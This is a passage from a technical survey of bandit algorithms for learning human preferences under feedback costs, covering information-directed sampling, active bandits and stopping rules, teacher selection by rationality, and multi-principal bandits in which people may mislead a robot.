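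Some mix of at most two actions always achieves the minimum. Another of Russo and Van Roy's examples shows why mixing matters. One arm is known to have a mean reward of 1/2, and the other has a mean reward of either 3/4 or 1/4. If an agent follows a deterministic rule that doesn't depend on the time step and picks the safe arm once, its beliefs don't change, so it picks the safe arm forever. An agent that gives the uncertain arm some probability will eventually try it.

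Russo and Van Roy originally measured information about which action is best. Jeon and Van Roy instead measure information about all the rates, which makes a large difference at the start. The agent learns from a single pull which outcome an arm tends to give, but the person is as likely to dislike that outcome as to like it, so the probability that each arm is best does not change. A single question doesn't change it either. Under the original measure, every action would yield zero information at the first step, and the ratio would be undefined. Measuring information about the rates avoids this problem because it counts what the agent learns from a first pull, even though that only becomes useful once an answer arrives. This comparison follows from the definitions, and the paper does not discuss it.

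The broader measure can also lead an agent to study things that don't matter. In an example from Russo and Van Roy, a shop can display as many products as it likes, so displaying all of them is always best. A related algorithm that gives weight to information about the customer's full ranking hides her favourite product to learn her second favourite. In the bandit alignment problem, information about an arm that is almost certainly bad still counts towards the denominator, although it is of little use to the agent.

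The first steps with two arms show how IDS chooses between pulls and questions. These figures are also calculated from the definitions, not taken from the paper. A pull and a question each yield about 0.193 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The pull has an expected regret of 0.093 and the question 1.593, so their ratios of squared regret to information are about 0.044 and 13. IDS therefore starts by pulling the arms in turn.

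Each further pull yields less information, roughly $1/(2n)$ nats once the agent has pulled the arm $n$ times, while a question it has not yet asked would still yield 0.193 nats. If the expected regret of a pull stays at its average of 0.093, IDS starts to mix in questions only when a pull yields less than about 0.0058 nats, which happens after about 85 pulls of each arm. Even then, the probability of asking the first question stays below about 6% per step. With 16 arms, there is more to gain from learning the person's preferences, and by the same calculation IDS starts to mix in questions after about 26 pulls of each arm.

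The agent starts cautiously. With two arms, it loses about 16 before it considers asking a question, as much as it would lose by asking ten. IDS looks only one step ahead, so an agent that planned for a long horizon might well ask earlier.

### Why IDS has sublinear regret

Jeon and Van Roy's main result, Theorem 9, bounds the regret of IDS by

$$\sqrt{33\ln(4T)}\;\left(|\mathcal{A}|\,T\right)^{3/4}$$

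Ignoring the logarithm, this grows as $T^{3/4}$, which is sublinear. It is a bound on Bayesian regret under the uniform priors.

The proof starts by rearranging the definition of the information ratio. The expected regret of a step is the square root of the ratio multiplied by the information gained. Adding up all the steps and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\text{Regret}(T) \le \sqrt{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}[\Gamma_t]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{I}(\theta,\phi;\,H_T)}$$

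This holds for any agent. If the ratios are small, the agent can have a large expected loss only on steps where it learns a lot, and the total amount it can learn is limited.

The next step is to bound that total. In the original version of IDS, the agent only needs to learn which action is best, which takes at most $\ln 16$, or about 2.8 nats, with 16 arms. The rates are continuous, so identifying them exactly would take infinite information. Jeon and Van Roy consider this realistic because it means the agent can never finish exploring. In $T$ steps, however, the agent can't learn the rates very precisely. Rounding each rate to a grid with spacing of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ loses almost nothing the agent could have learned from its observations, and specifying a point on that grid takes about $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(4T)$ nats. The total is at most $|\mathcal{A}|\ln(4T)$, or about 243 nats for 16 arms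 and a million steps.

IDS minimises the ratio at every step, so its ratio can't exceed that of any other rule given the same history. Jeon and Van Roy therefore bound the ratio of a rule that is easier to analyse. This rule picks an arm as Thompson sampling would, then asks about that arm with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise pulls it.

The expected regret of this rule has a part due to pulling arms that aren't the best and a part due to asking. The loss from a pull depends on both of the arm's rates, so the proof relates it to the information from a pull and a question together. The rule asks only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, and this part of the ratio is at most of order $|\mathcal{A}|/\varepsilon$ per step. Asking costs at most $2\varepsilon$ per step on average. But an observation can yield as little as about $1/(4T)$ nats late in the run, so this part of the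 ratio can reach $32\varepsilon^2T$. Over all the steps, the sum of the ratios is at most about

$$\frac{|\mathcal{A}|\,T}{\varepsilon} + 32\,\varepsilon^2T^2$$

A small $\varepsilon$ keeps the fees low, but the agent learns little about what the person wants. Jeon and Van Roy set it to $\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|/T}$. With 16 arms and a million steps, the agent asks a question about once every 177 steps. Combining the resulting bound on the ratios with the bound on total information gives the theorem.

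Setting $\varepsilon$ to $(|\mathcal{A}|/T)^{1/3}$ instead makes the two terms grow at the same rate and, for long horizons, lowers the regret bound to order $|\mathcal{A}|^{5/6}T^{2/3}$, again ignoring logarithms. The paper does not derive this improvement, although it follows from the paper's inequalities alone.

The proof also implies a guarantee for Thompson sampling that Jeon and Van Roy don't mention. The first inequality holds for every agent, and they bound the ratio of the simpler rule, Thompson sampling with occasional questions about the arm it has just picked, after any possible history. This rule therefore has the same guarantee as IDS and achieves sublinear regret if the rate of asking suits the horizon. So the theorem doesn't show that IDS is better than the simpler rule, and the experiment didn't compare the two.

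The theorem establishes how regret grows in the long run, but its bound is also too large to give a useful estimate of what IDS would lose at ordinary horizons. With 16 arms and a million steps, the bound is about 9.5 million, although no agent can lose more than 2 per step, or 2 million in all. It takes about four trillion steps for the bound to fall below the regret of an agent that never asks.

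Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2020) had already analyzed IDS with unobserved rewards in *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring*, for problems in which rewards and observations are linear in the unknown parameters. They proved that, ignoring logarithms, the worst-case regret of such a problem with finitely many actions is zero, of order $\sqrt{T}$, of order $T^{2/3}$, or linear. An agent can achieve $\sqrt{T}$ if it can learn all it needs from actions that might still be best. If it has to take actions that are certain to be inferior, no algorithm does better than $T^{2/3}$ on the hardest instances, and IDS matches that rate. *Mirror Descent and the Information Ratio* (2020) also bounds the Bayesian regret of IDS in partial monitoring, using a more general form of the information ratio.

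The bandit alignment problem resembles the $T^{2/3}$ case, because its questions are necessary but never the best action. But the classification doesn't settle its regret rate, because the mean reward isn't linear (it contains a product of two unknown rates) and Jeon and Van Roy average over a prior instead of taking the worst case.

### The experiment

Jeon and Van Roy then simulated the problem with 16 arms. They drew ten random instances from the uniform priors and compared IDS with two explore-then-exploit agents, one exploring for 3,200 steps and the other for 16,000. While exploring, these two agents tried each of the 32 actions equally often, so they observed each rate 100 and 500 times, respectively.

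The regret of both explore-then-exploit agents grew linearly while they explored, rose more slowly for a time after they stopped, and then approached linear growth again. Even 500 observations of each rate did not identify the best arm in every instance. Exploring also added a lot of regret. Half of the exploratory steps were questions, so under the priors the average loss during exploration should be about 1.05 per step, or roughly 3,400 for the shorter phase and 16,900 for the longer one.

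The regret of IDS grew roughly as the square root of time, more slowly than the theorem's upper bound. Jeon and Van Roy plotted it beside a reference line of $16\sqrt{t}$. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the true rate is $\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|T}$, as in the ordinary Bernoulli bandit. Ten instances over a limited range of steps are weak evidence for a growth rate, since curves that grow as $T^{1/2}$ and $T^{2/3}$ can look alike over short horizons.

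The comparison also favors IDS. Neither competitor adjusted its questions to what it had learned, and both put as much effort into arms that already looked bad as into promising ones. A stronger test would include an agent that drops bad arms early, or Thompson sampling with occasional questions. IDS also had a correct prior, because the instances came from the uniform distributions it assumed.

The experiment used no human data. The simulated person answered each question at random with a fixed probability $\theta_a$, and the same number determined how much she valued the outcome. An agent could therefore learn her preferences to any precision by repeating the question often enough, losing 1 unit of reward each time.

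## When should a learner stop paying for human feedback?

Repeating a question makes an agent's estimate more precise, but eventually the extra precision is worth less than the fee. In *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Schulze and Evans (2018) give the example of a trial comparing two cheap treatments, where doctors charge £5,000 to evaluate each patient. After 200 patients, the treatments look almost equally good. Whether to continue depends on how large the difference between the treatments could still be, how many later patients it would affect and what each evaluation costs.

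### Paying to see the reward

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, turn this decision into a bandit problem, which they first presented at a workshop in 2016. In their active bandit, the agent pulls an arm in each round and chooses whether to pay a fixed fee $c$ to see the reward. It collects the reward either way. With a known horizon $T$, its regret is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mu^* - R_t + cQ_t\right)\right]$$

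where $\mu^*$ is the mean of the best arm, $R_t$ is the reward in round $t$, and $Q_t$ is 1 if the agent pays in that round and 0 otherwise. An agent that always pulls the best arm but pays a fee of 2 in a hundred rounds has an expected regret of 200.

In Jeon and Van Roy's bandit alignment problem, asking a question takes a whole step, but the agent sees the outcomes of its pulls without asking. An agent in the active bandit can pull and ask in the same step, but it learns nothing unless it gives up some reward to ask.

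### Four classes of worst-case regret

The active bandit is a partial monitoring problem with two actions for each arm, one with payment and one without. Kirschner and colleagues proved that linear partial monitoring problems fall into four classes according to how fast regret grows: trivial (no regret), easy ($\sqrt{T}$), hard ($T^{2/3}$) and hopeless (linear). These growth rates were already known for simpler problems. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) established them for problems with two possible outcomes, except some degenerate cases, and *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completed the classification for all finite problems.

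Variations on the active bandit can illustrate all four difficulty classes. With only one arm, the problem is trivial because there is nothing to learn. With several arms and no fee, it is an ordinary bandit, which is easy. A fee for seeing rewards makes it hard, because an action that includes a payment is never the best one. If the agent couldn't see rewards even by paying, the problem would be hopeless.

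The classification ignores the size of the fee, so the problem falls in the same class whether the fee is 0.01 or 50. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) acknowledges that it deals only with how regret depends on the horizon. Krueger and colleagues wanted an algorithm that also responds to the fee.

### Why a fee raises regret from $\sqrt{T}$ to $T^{2/3}$

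Suppose the means of two arms differ by a gap $\Delta$. Telling the arms apart takes roughly $1/\Delta^2$ observations. In an ordinary bandit, each observation adds at most $\Delta$ to the regret, the reward lost by pulling the worse arm, so finding the better arm adds about $1/\Delta$ in total. Settling on the wrong arm for all $T$ rounds instead adds $\Delta T$. These two amounts are equal when $\Delta = 1/\sqrt{T}$, and both are then about $\sqrt{T}$. With a million rounds, the hardest gap is 0.001 and the regret is about 1,000.

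In an active bandit, each observation also costs $c$, however close the arms are. Telling the arms apart costs about $c/\Delta^2$, which equals $\Delta T$, the loss from playing the worse arm in every round, when $\Delta = (c/T)^{1/3}$. With a fee of 1 and a million rounds, this hardest gap is 0.01, and the agent can either pay for about 10,000 observations or risk losing 10,000 over the million rounds. With a gap of 0.1, it can find the better arm for about 100. With a gap of 0.001, it should not try, because finding the better arm would cost about a million and a mistake would cost only 1,000.

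These figures leave out constant factors. If both means are close to 1/2 and differ by 0.01, an agent that splits 10,000 observations evenly between the arms still picks the wrong arm about 16% of the time. Reducing that to about 2% takes 40,000 observations.

Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues proved in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (2023) that no algorithm can have worst-case regret below order $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, where $c$ is the fee per observation and $T$ is the number of rounds. They consider a set of coins, all fair except one, which has a slight bias chosen to make the problem as hard as possible. An agent that buys few observations loses reward because it can't reliably find the biased coin, and one that buys many loses as much in fees. Multiplying the fee by eight only doubles the bound.

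### Why common exploration rules can't decide when to ask

Krueger and colleagues pointed out that Thompson sampling and upper confidence bound algorithms would never pay for feedback, because pulling an arm and paying is always worse by $c$ than pulling the same arm for free. Jeon and Van Roy used the same argument in the bandit alignment problem eight years later, without citing them.

Schulze and Evans add that an agent does no better if it learns the value of each action by trial and error. It finds that paying always lowers the reward, so it learns not to pay. These methods can still help choose which arm to observe, but the agent needs a separate rule for whether to pay.

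A learner that pays for feedback only when the next observation is worth more than the fee tends to stop too early, because a single observation rarely changes which arm looks best. Suppose an agent starts from uniform priors and has seen six successes in ten pulls of arm A and four in ten of arm B. Its estimates are 0.58 and 0.42. One more success for B would raise B's estimate to only 0.46, and one more failure for A would lower A's to 0.54. Neither result would lead the agent to switch, so the next observation is worth nothing by itself and the agent stops asking. But B still has a 20% chance of being better, and the expected loss from committing to A is about 0.022 per round, or roughly 220 over another 10,000 rounds.

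The agent therefore has to consider the value of several observations in a row. In principle, it could work backwards from the last round through every possible history. According to Krueger and colleagues, this takes on the order of $T^{2K}$ steps for $K$ Bernoulli arms, or $10^{48}$ for six arms and 10,000 rounds.

Schulze and Evans approximated this calculation by simulating up to 200,000 possible futures before each decision. Their agent faced two arms with means of 0.2 and 0.8 and a fee of 0.5. With horizons between about 15 and 40 rounds, its reward came close to that of always pulling the better arm, minus the fees for up to three questions. But at a horizon of 15, after 100,000 simulations, the agent still wrongly rated asking in the first round below not asking. An answer is worth its fee only if the agent uses it well afterwards, and in most simulated futures it did not.

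### The mind-changing cost heuristic

Krueger and colleagues proposed a cheaper approach, which they call the mind-changing cost heuristic. The agent first estimates $\hat m$, the number of consecutive observations it would need for the second-best arm to catch up with the best:

$$\hat m = \max\left\{1,\ \left\lceil 2\min_i \big((n_i+1)\hat\Delta_i\big)^2 \right\rceil\right\}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of observations of arm $i$, $\hat\Delta_i$ is the estimated gap between that arm and the current best, and the minimum is over the other arms. The agent pays only if $c\hat m$ is less than $\alpha$ times the regret it expects from committing now, so a larger $\alpha$ makes it pay for feedback in more cases. Once the condition fails, the agent commits to the arm that looks best and never pays again.

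In the example with arms A and B, $\hat m$ is 7 and the expected regret from committing is about 220. If $\alpha$ is 1 and the fee is 2, enough feedback to change the agent's choice would cost about 14, so the agent keeps asking. At a fee of 50, that feedback would cost 350, so the agent commits to A.

Krueger and colleagues tested the heuristic over 10,000 rounds with fees of 2 and 50. One alternative asked for feedback with probability $1/t$ in round $t$, and another asked until its rule for choosing arms settled on a single arm. Both sometimes did badly because they ignore the fee. A third, the knowledge gradient, estimates the value of several observations in a row. The heuristic never quite beat the other methods, but it was more robust to changes in the fee.

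They also compared the heuristic with an agent that stopped paying at a preset round. This test had a fee of 2 and six arms, one with a mean of 0.7, one with 0.5 and four with 0.4. The heuristic had slightly lower average regret, and its results depended much less on $\alpha$ than the other agent's did on the stopping round. This makes the heuristic more practical, because the best stopping round depends on the gaps, which the agent does not know. But the tests were small, and Krueger and colleagues did not prove a regret bound for the heuristic.

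Schulze and Evans later adapted the heuristic to problems in which actions change the agent's state. They replaced $\hat m$, which is difficult to estimate there, with a number the experimenter has to tune. On 25 random problems, their planning method earned an average of 60.2, compared with 55.7 for asking about each action a fixed number of times and 48.5 for the heuristic. Without tuning for each type of problem, the heuristic made the agent ask far too often.

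### Stopping rules with guarantees

Tucker and colleagues developed stopping rules whose regret matches the lower bound in its dependence on $c$ and $T$, up to logarithmic factors. The simplest, Fixed-N, runs an ordinary bandit algorithm, pays in the first $n$ rounds and then continues without paying. If the algorithm's regret over $n$ rounds of free feedback is at most $\kappa\sqrt{n}$, and its average loss does not get worse once it stops paying, the total is at most

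$$cn + \frac{\kappa T}{\sqrt{n}}$$

which is smallest at $n = (\kappa T/2c)^{2/3}$.

$\kappa$ has to cover the worst case, so Fixed-N can request feedback far more often than necessary. With two arms, 10,000 rounds, a fee of 1 and a 5% allowance for failure, the value Tucker and colleagues use gives about 3,500 paid rounds. The agent pays in all of them even if one arm is obviously better after fifty rounds.

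Their Worth-it-Width rule adapts to the evidence. It stops when the agent can tell which arm is better, or when the largest gap that is still plausible falls below

$$w = \left(\frac{8c\ln(2KT/\delta)}{T}\right)^{1/3}$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. For any smaller gap, choosing the wrong arm costs less than finding the right one. With two arms, a million rounds, a fee of 1 and $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold is about 0.053. This is five times the hardest gap in the rough calculation, because the guarantee requires the agent to be almost certain.

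Under a third rule, Delta Max Regret, the learner pays for feedback when one more observation would lower an upper bound on future regret by more than the fee. The learner looks only one observation ahead, but the rule avoids the earlier difficulty because the bound can shrink even if the ranking of the arms stays the same.

In simulations with two arms and a fee of 1, the mind-changing heuristic committed earlier than Delta Max Regret but was much more likely to choose the wrong arm. The heuristic did better when gaps were small and horizons short, because a wrong choice then lost little reward. Delta Max Regret did better with larger gaps and longer horizons.

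Delta Max Regret also works in contextual bandits, where it can pay for feedback only in informative contexts. Tucker and colleagues tested it for 1,000 rounds on data from Yahoo's front page, with fees of 0.01 and 0.1. It did as well as a regression model trained on all the data without fees.

*The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) studies arms with different fees and related rewards, so an agent can learn about an expensive arm by observing cheaper ones like it. In simulations with 50 arms and 2,000 rounds, the paper's two algorithms had lower regret than Fixed-N and Worth-it-Width. Worth-it-Width can't use the relations between arms. When fees varied, Schur and colleagues also ran both older rules as if every arm had the highest fee.

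### Is it right to stop for good?

Krueger and colleagues argue that the best strategy is to pay for feedback for some number of rounds and then stop for good. The agent learns nothing in a round when it doesn't pay, so it faces the same decision in the next round with less time left to use any feedback.

Schur and colleagues prove a more general version. They show how to convert any strategy into one that makes all the paid pulls first, then picks one of the unpaid pulls at random and repeats that arm until the end. The new strategy's expected regret is no higher than the original's on any instance.

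Jeon and Van Roy's theorem that explore-then-exploit has linear regret doesn't conflict with this, because it covers only exploration phases whose length stays fixed as the horizon grows. An agent that knows the horizon can explore for longer when a mistake would affect more rounds. If it pays for feedback in about $T^{2/3}$ rounds over a horizon of $T$, it pays 10,000 times in a million rounds (1%) and a million times in a billion (0.1%). Its chance of a serious mistake also falls as the horizon grows.

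When the horizon is unknown, an agent can't safely stop paying for feedback permanently. Tucker and colleagues start with an assumed horizon and double it each time the agent runs past it, keeping the data already collected. The agent may start paying again after each doubling, but it pays less often over time, which avoids the linear regret of asking for feedback at a fixed rate.

The proof also requires that the agent learn nothing in rounds when it doesn't ask for feedback, and that the arms never change. The bandit alignment problem does not meet the first condition. An agent might pull an arm without asking for feedback until it knows that the outcome is nearly always 1, and only then have a good reason to ask whether the person likes that outcome. *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) drops the second condition and gives the agent a fixed budget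 of queries while the arms' means drift. An agent that used all its queries early could not find out that a different arm had become the best.

### Average regret and worst-case regret

Jeon and Van Roy conjecture that the regret of information-directed sampling grows as $\sqrt{T}$, which is slower than the worst-case rate of $T^{2/3}$ for active bandits. The two rates are compatible because the conjecture is about regret averaged over a fixed prior.

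Suppose the agent explores for $m$ rounds, at a cost proportional to $m$, and then commits. Its estimates are off by about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so it is likely to choose wrongly only if the gap between the two best arms is smaller than that. In the worst case the gap is about that size, and the agent loses $1/\sqrt{m}$ per round. The total cost over $T$ rounds is about $m + T/\sqrt{m}$, which is smallest when $m$ is of order $T^{2/3}$.

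Under a smooth prior, such a small gap has probability of only about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so the average loss per round is about $1/m$. *Rate-optimal Bayesian Simple Regret in Best Arm Identification* (Komiyama, Ariu and colleagues, 2021) proved this rate for ordinary bandits. Total regret is now about $m + T/m$, which is smallest when $m$ is about $\sqrt{T}$ and is then also of order $\sqrt{T}$. If this is right, even explore-then-exploit could achieve the conjectured rate in the bandit alignment problem, provided the exploration phase lengthened with the horizon. The constant could be large, because with 16 arms the agent has to explore 32 actions.

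An ideal adaptive rule might do better still if it could identify the size of the gap with little paid feedback. It would pay about $1/\Delta^2$ to find the better arm when that was worthwhile and otherwise accept a loss of at most $\Delta T$. Averaging the smaller of these amounts over gaps spread evenly between 0 and 1 gives about $1.5\,T^{1/3}$. For a million rounds and a fee of 1, that is 150, compared with about 2,000 for the fixed exploration phase and 10,000 for the hardest gap. This estimate is optimistic because the agent also has to pay to learn the gap.

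As the horizon grows, the hardest gap shrinks, and a fixed prior puts less and less probability near it. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) shows that, under suitable conditions, the best achievable worst-case regret equals the best achievable Bayesian regret under the least favourable prior. That prior can change with the horizon to keep its probability on the hardest gaps, whereas Jeon and Van Roy's uniform prior is fixed.

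For a fixed instance, Schur and colleagues prove that regret grows even more slowly, only logarithmically with the horizon, although the fee still increases it. For two arms with a gap of 0.1, a fee of 1 and a reward variance of 1, their lower bound is about $420\ln T$, compared with $20\ln T$ without a fee.

*Suboptimal Performance of the Bayes Optimal Algorithm in Frequentist Best Arm Identification* (2022) shows that, for an agent that explores and then picks one arm, the algorithm with the lowest average loss over a prior can still do poorly on some instances. For a fixed set of means, the expected loss of some simple methods falls exponentially with the number of observations, but this algorithm's loss does not fall that fast.

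## What changes when several people of different reliability or different values give feedback?

An agent that can ask several people has to decide whom to ask as well as when. Freedman and colleagues point to three well-known RLHF projects in which annotators and researchers disagreed on 23% to 37% of comparisons, yet all three treated the feedback as coming from one person. People may disagree because some of them make mistakes or because they want different things. In the hidden utility bandit, all disagreement comes from mistakes, while another model, the multi-principal bandit, allows for different values.

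### Teachers with known reliability and prices

In the hidden utility bandit, the agent either pulls an arm to get an item of unseen utility or pays a teacher to compare two items. The version that Freedman and colleagues published in May 2026 allows several teachers, and the agent knows each one's rationality parameter $\beta$ and price. The agent chooses which teacher to ask, but the two items are drawn at random.

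In the main example, a system recommends conferences to a PhD student. The items are types of paper, the arms are conferences and the teachers are professors. An application paper is worth 8 to the student, a benchmark paper 5 and a theory paper 1. The table shows each conference's mix of papers, its average value, and what that average would be if application papers were worth only 6.

| Conference | Application | Benchmark | Theory | Average value | Average if application papers are worth 6 |
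|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 80% | 0% | 20% | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| ICML | 20% | 80% | 0% | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| AAAI | 20% | 20% | 60% | 3.2 | 2.8 |

The student ranks the three types of paper in the same order either way, but the best conference changes from ICLR to ICML, so the system can't choose well from the ranking alone. With the other two utilities fixed, ICLR is best only if an application paper is worth at least 1.33 more than a benchmark paper. A professor who never makes mistakes would prefer the application paper whether the difference was 1 or 3, so the system could not learn from his answers which conference is best.

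### Why a less reliable teacher can reveal more

A teacher who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal how much two items differ in value, because mistakes are more common when the values are close. If a professor picks the application paper 95% of the time, the difference is probably larger than if he picks it 60% of the time.

Let $\Delta$ be the difference in utility and $p = 1/(1+e^{-\beta\Delta})$ the probability that the teacher picks the better item. A small increase in $\Delta$ raises $p$ by $\beta p(1-p)$ per unit, and the variance of a single answer is $p(1-p)$. Squaring the first quantity and dividing by the second gives the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one answer reveals about $\Delta$:

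$$I = \beta^2 p(1-p)$$

After $n$ answers, the standard error of the estimated difference is roughly $1/\sqrt{nI}$. A larger $\beta$ makes the answers more sensitive to the difference, but eventually the teacher makes too few mistakes to estimate it from.

These figures come from this formula, not from Freedman and colleagues. For a difference of 3, the information peaks at about 0.049 when $\beta$ is 0.8. In general, the best $\beta$ is about $2.4/\Delta$, so the most informative teacher picks the better item about 92% of the time, whatever the difference.

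The three professors in the example have $\beta$ values of 0, 0.01 and 50. The first answers at random. The third would pick the worse of two papers that differ by 3 about once in $10^{65}$ answers. Freedman and colleagues note that asking the second can therefore be more informative. This is true once the system knows the ranking, but the second professor picks the better paper only 50.75% of the time, and each of his answers contains about 2,000 times less information than an answer at the most informative $\beta$. If the system asked him about application and benchmark papers at all 1,000 steps of an experiment, the standard error would still be about 6.3, too large to distinguish a difference of 3 from one of 1.33. A professor with a $\beta$ of 0.8 would need only about 30 answers, if the system already knew the other utilities. The example shows why the size of a difference matters,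 but the system could not learn that size from any of the three professors within 1,000 steps.

Freedman and colleagues also give an upper bound on the number of queries needed to learn the utilities, but it can't be right as stated. The bound gets smaller as the required confidence rises, and it is zero for a teacher who never makes mistakes.

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) tested the value of noisy teachers more directly. An agent had to learn how much cleanliness, vegan options and spiciness matter in a restaurant by questioning 21 simulated teachers with $\beta$ values from 0 to 4. At each step, it received two random restaurants and asked the teacher whose comparison should most improve its beliefs. Over 100 runs of 100 questions each, it learned these weights more accurately than agents that always asked the most rational teacher,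 always asked one with a $\beta$ of 1, or picked a teacher at random.

The most useful $\beta$ fell during the experiment. At first the agent had to learn which restaurant was better, and reliable teachers reveal that fastest. Once it was fairly sure which was better, it learned more about the size of the difference from less reliable teachers. But asking questions carried no penalty and recommending restaurants earned no reward, so the agent never had to decide whether an answer was worth asking for.

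Both models assume that the agent knows each teacher's $\beta$. An agent can't infer it from comparisons alone, because a reliable teacher judging a small difference gives the same answers as an unreliable one judging a large difference. Freedman and colleagues show that an agent can estimate the ratio of two teachers' $\beta$ values by asking both about the same pair. In simulations with true values of 0.01 and 1, they rescaled the larger estimate to 1 and found a mean squared error of 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. That is small enough to identify the less reliable teacher but much larger than that teacher's true $\beta$ of 0.01.

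Ratios between utility gaps may be enough to choose an arm. For example, ICLR is a better choice than ICML whenever the utility gap between application and benchmark papers is more than a third of the gap between benchmark and theory papers. The agent needs the absolute size of these gaps only when it weighs better recommendations against a teacher's fee.

### Active teacher selection

Freedman and colleagues developed active teacher selection, a method for deciding when to ask for feedback and which teacher to ask. They first convert the hidden utility bandit into a partially observable Markov decision process. The hidden state consists of the items' utilities and the arms' probabilities, and it never changes.

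The agent then plans by tree search, simulating possible sequences of pulls, questions and observations and choosing the action with the best estimated long-run reward. At the end of each simulated sequence, it estimates the remaining reward by assuming it will keep pulling the arm that looks best at that point. This worked better in tests than assuming random pulls or random actions. Given enough simulations, the search converges to the best action for the agent's current beliefs, but Freedman and colleagues do not prove how close it gets with a limited number.

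Freedman and colleagues tested active teacher selection on 20 versions of the conference problem, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps on each. The alternatives included agents that explored at random for 50, 100 or 200 steps and then committed to one conference. Active teacher selection earned the most discounted reward and estimated the utilities most accurately. It found the best conference about as often as the agents that explored for 100 or 200 steps, but asked fewer questions early on. When the professors charged higher fees, it asked less often and took longer to find the best conference.

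This comparison favours active teacher selection, partly because early rewards count for more. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Freedman and colleagues report for related experiments on the same task, the first 50, 100 and 200 steps account for about 39%, 63% and 87% of the total weight. An agent that explores at random for 200 steps therefore has little left to gain, even if it then chooses perfectly.

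The agents with fixed exploration also had to estimate utilities from the answers of the second professor, whose $\beta$ is 0.01. By the calculation above, 200 steps of his answers should be almost useless. Yet Freedman and colleagues report that these agents chose the best conference about twice as often as an agent choosing at random. This result is hard to explain if they used the published value of $\beta$.

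Another experiment isolates the choice of teacher more cleanly. Freedman and colleagues kept the same planner but assigned each question to a random professor. This version earned less and pulled all three arms about equally often, so it usually failed to identify the best conference. The size of the effect probably depends on how much the teachers differ. Here, one professor was reliable and the other two answered at random or nearly so, so about two-thirds of the randomly assigned questions were nearly worthless.

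Freedman and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated COVID-19 vaccine trial. The arms are vaccine A, vaccine B and no vaccine, and the items are a patient's symptoms (none, a cough or a fever). The "teachers" are tests that differ in accuracy and price: a symptom survey at \$1.20, an antigen test at \$42 and a PCR test at \$62. Active teacher selection identified the better vaccine with few tests. But an agent that picked arms at random and never paid for a test earned slightly more reward on average, even though it never learned which vaccine was better.

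In principle, an optimal planner can't do worse on average than an agent that never tests, because it could also choose never to test. The result doesn't contradict this, because the experiment used a single fixed problem and an approximate planner. It does show that the reward did not fully capture the goal of identifying the best vaccine. A real trial is valuable largely because of the patients who receive the vaccine afterwards, and the model could include them by running for longer and discounting later reward less.

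### People who want different things

All these results assume the teachers share one utility function. If a professor really prefers theory papers, the system treats his answers as mistakes. It might also give him a low $\beta$ because he disagrees with everyone else, and then stop asking him. Freedman and colleagues warn that biased estimates of rationality could exclude the perspectives of whole groups in this way. Pooling comparisons from people who disagree creates a similar problem in RLHF.

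The multi-principal bandit is the "bandit apprentice" game that Fickinger and colleagues introduced in July 2020. Each person knows her own reward for each arm, and these rewards stay fixed. At each step, the robot either pulls an arm or picks a person to pull one, and it sees only which arm she chose. The robot tries to maximise the average reward across people, and its regret is the average reward lost by not pulling the arm with the highest average from the start. A person's pull adds to regret if she chooses an arm that is worse for the group.

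Each person's rewards must add up to 1. This stops anyone from counting for more just because their rewards are on a larger scale, but it also assumes that no one has more at stake than anyone else.

With a single person who never makes mistakes, the robot can let her pull once and copy her from then on, with no regret. With several such people, Fickinger and colleagues prove that an explore-then-exploit robot can have linear regret, because each person reveals only their favourite arm. In an example from the December 2020 version of the paper, one person values three arms at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Neither person ever pulls the middle arm, although it is the best compromise, with an average value of 0.4 compared with 0.3 for each of the others.

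A different exploration schedule wouldn't help. Suppose instead that one person valued the arms at 0.6, 0 and 0.4, and the other valued them at 0.4, 0 and 0.6. They would make the same choices as before, but the middle arm would now be worthless to both. The robot can't tell the two cases apart, so any strategy loses at least 0.08 per step in one of them.

As in the conference problem, mistakes would help. If people pulled arms with probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is their reward, then with a $\beta$ of 2 each person would pull the middle arm 34% of the time in the first case and 15% in the second. A robot that knew $\beta$ could distinguish the cases after a few dozen pulls. (These probabilities and the lower bound of 0.08 are calculations from the model, not results in the paper.)

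### When it pays to mislead the robot

People with different values may also have a reason to mislead the robot. Suppose two people take turns setting a thermostat, and a robot then keeps it at the average of their settings. If one person wants 22°C and the other sets it to 18°C, the first can get 22°C by setting it to 26°C. Fickinger and colleagues show that a person can efficiently compute such exaggerated demonstrations when the robot uses a common type of inverse reinforcement learning, in which it tries to match the average features of everyone's behaviour.

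This is an instance of a general problem with collective decisions. Gibbard's theorem, a result from voting theory, implies that almost any way of combining people's choices sometimes rewards dishonesty. The exceptions are rules that let one person decide, rules that allow only two outcomes, and random mixtures of these rules.

But misleading the robot has a downside if people have to live with what they demonstrate. The person with the thermostat has to sit in a room at 26°C until the robot takes over. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this can make honesty worthwhile.

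Suppose three people each pull one of three arms, and the robot then pulls the most popular one, breaking ties at random. One person values the arms at 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Of the other two, one pulls the second arm and the other pulls the third. If she honestly pulls the first arm, the result is a three-way tie, and the robot's pull is worth 0.33 to her on average. If she pulls the second arm instead, it wins and is worth 0.4 to her. She does better by misleading the robot if her own pull gives her no reward. If she also receives the reward from her own pull, she gets 0.93 in total by being honest and only 0.80 by misleading the robot.

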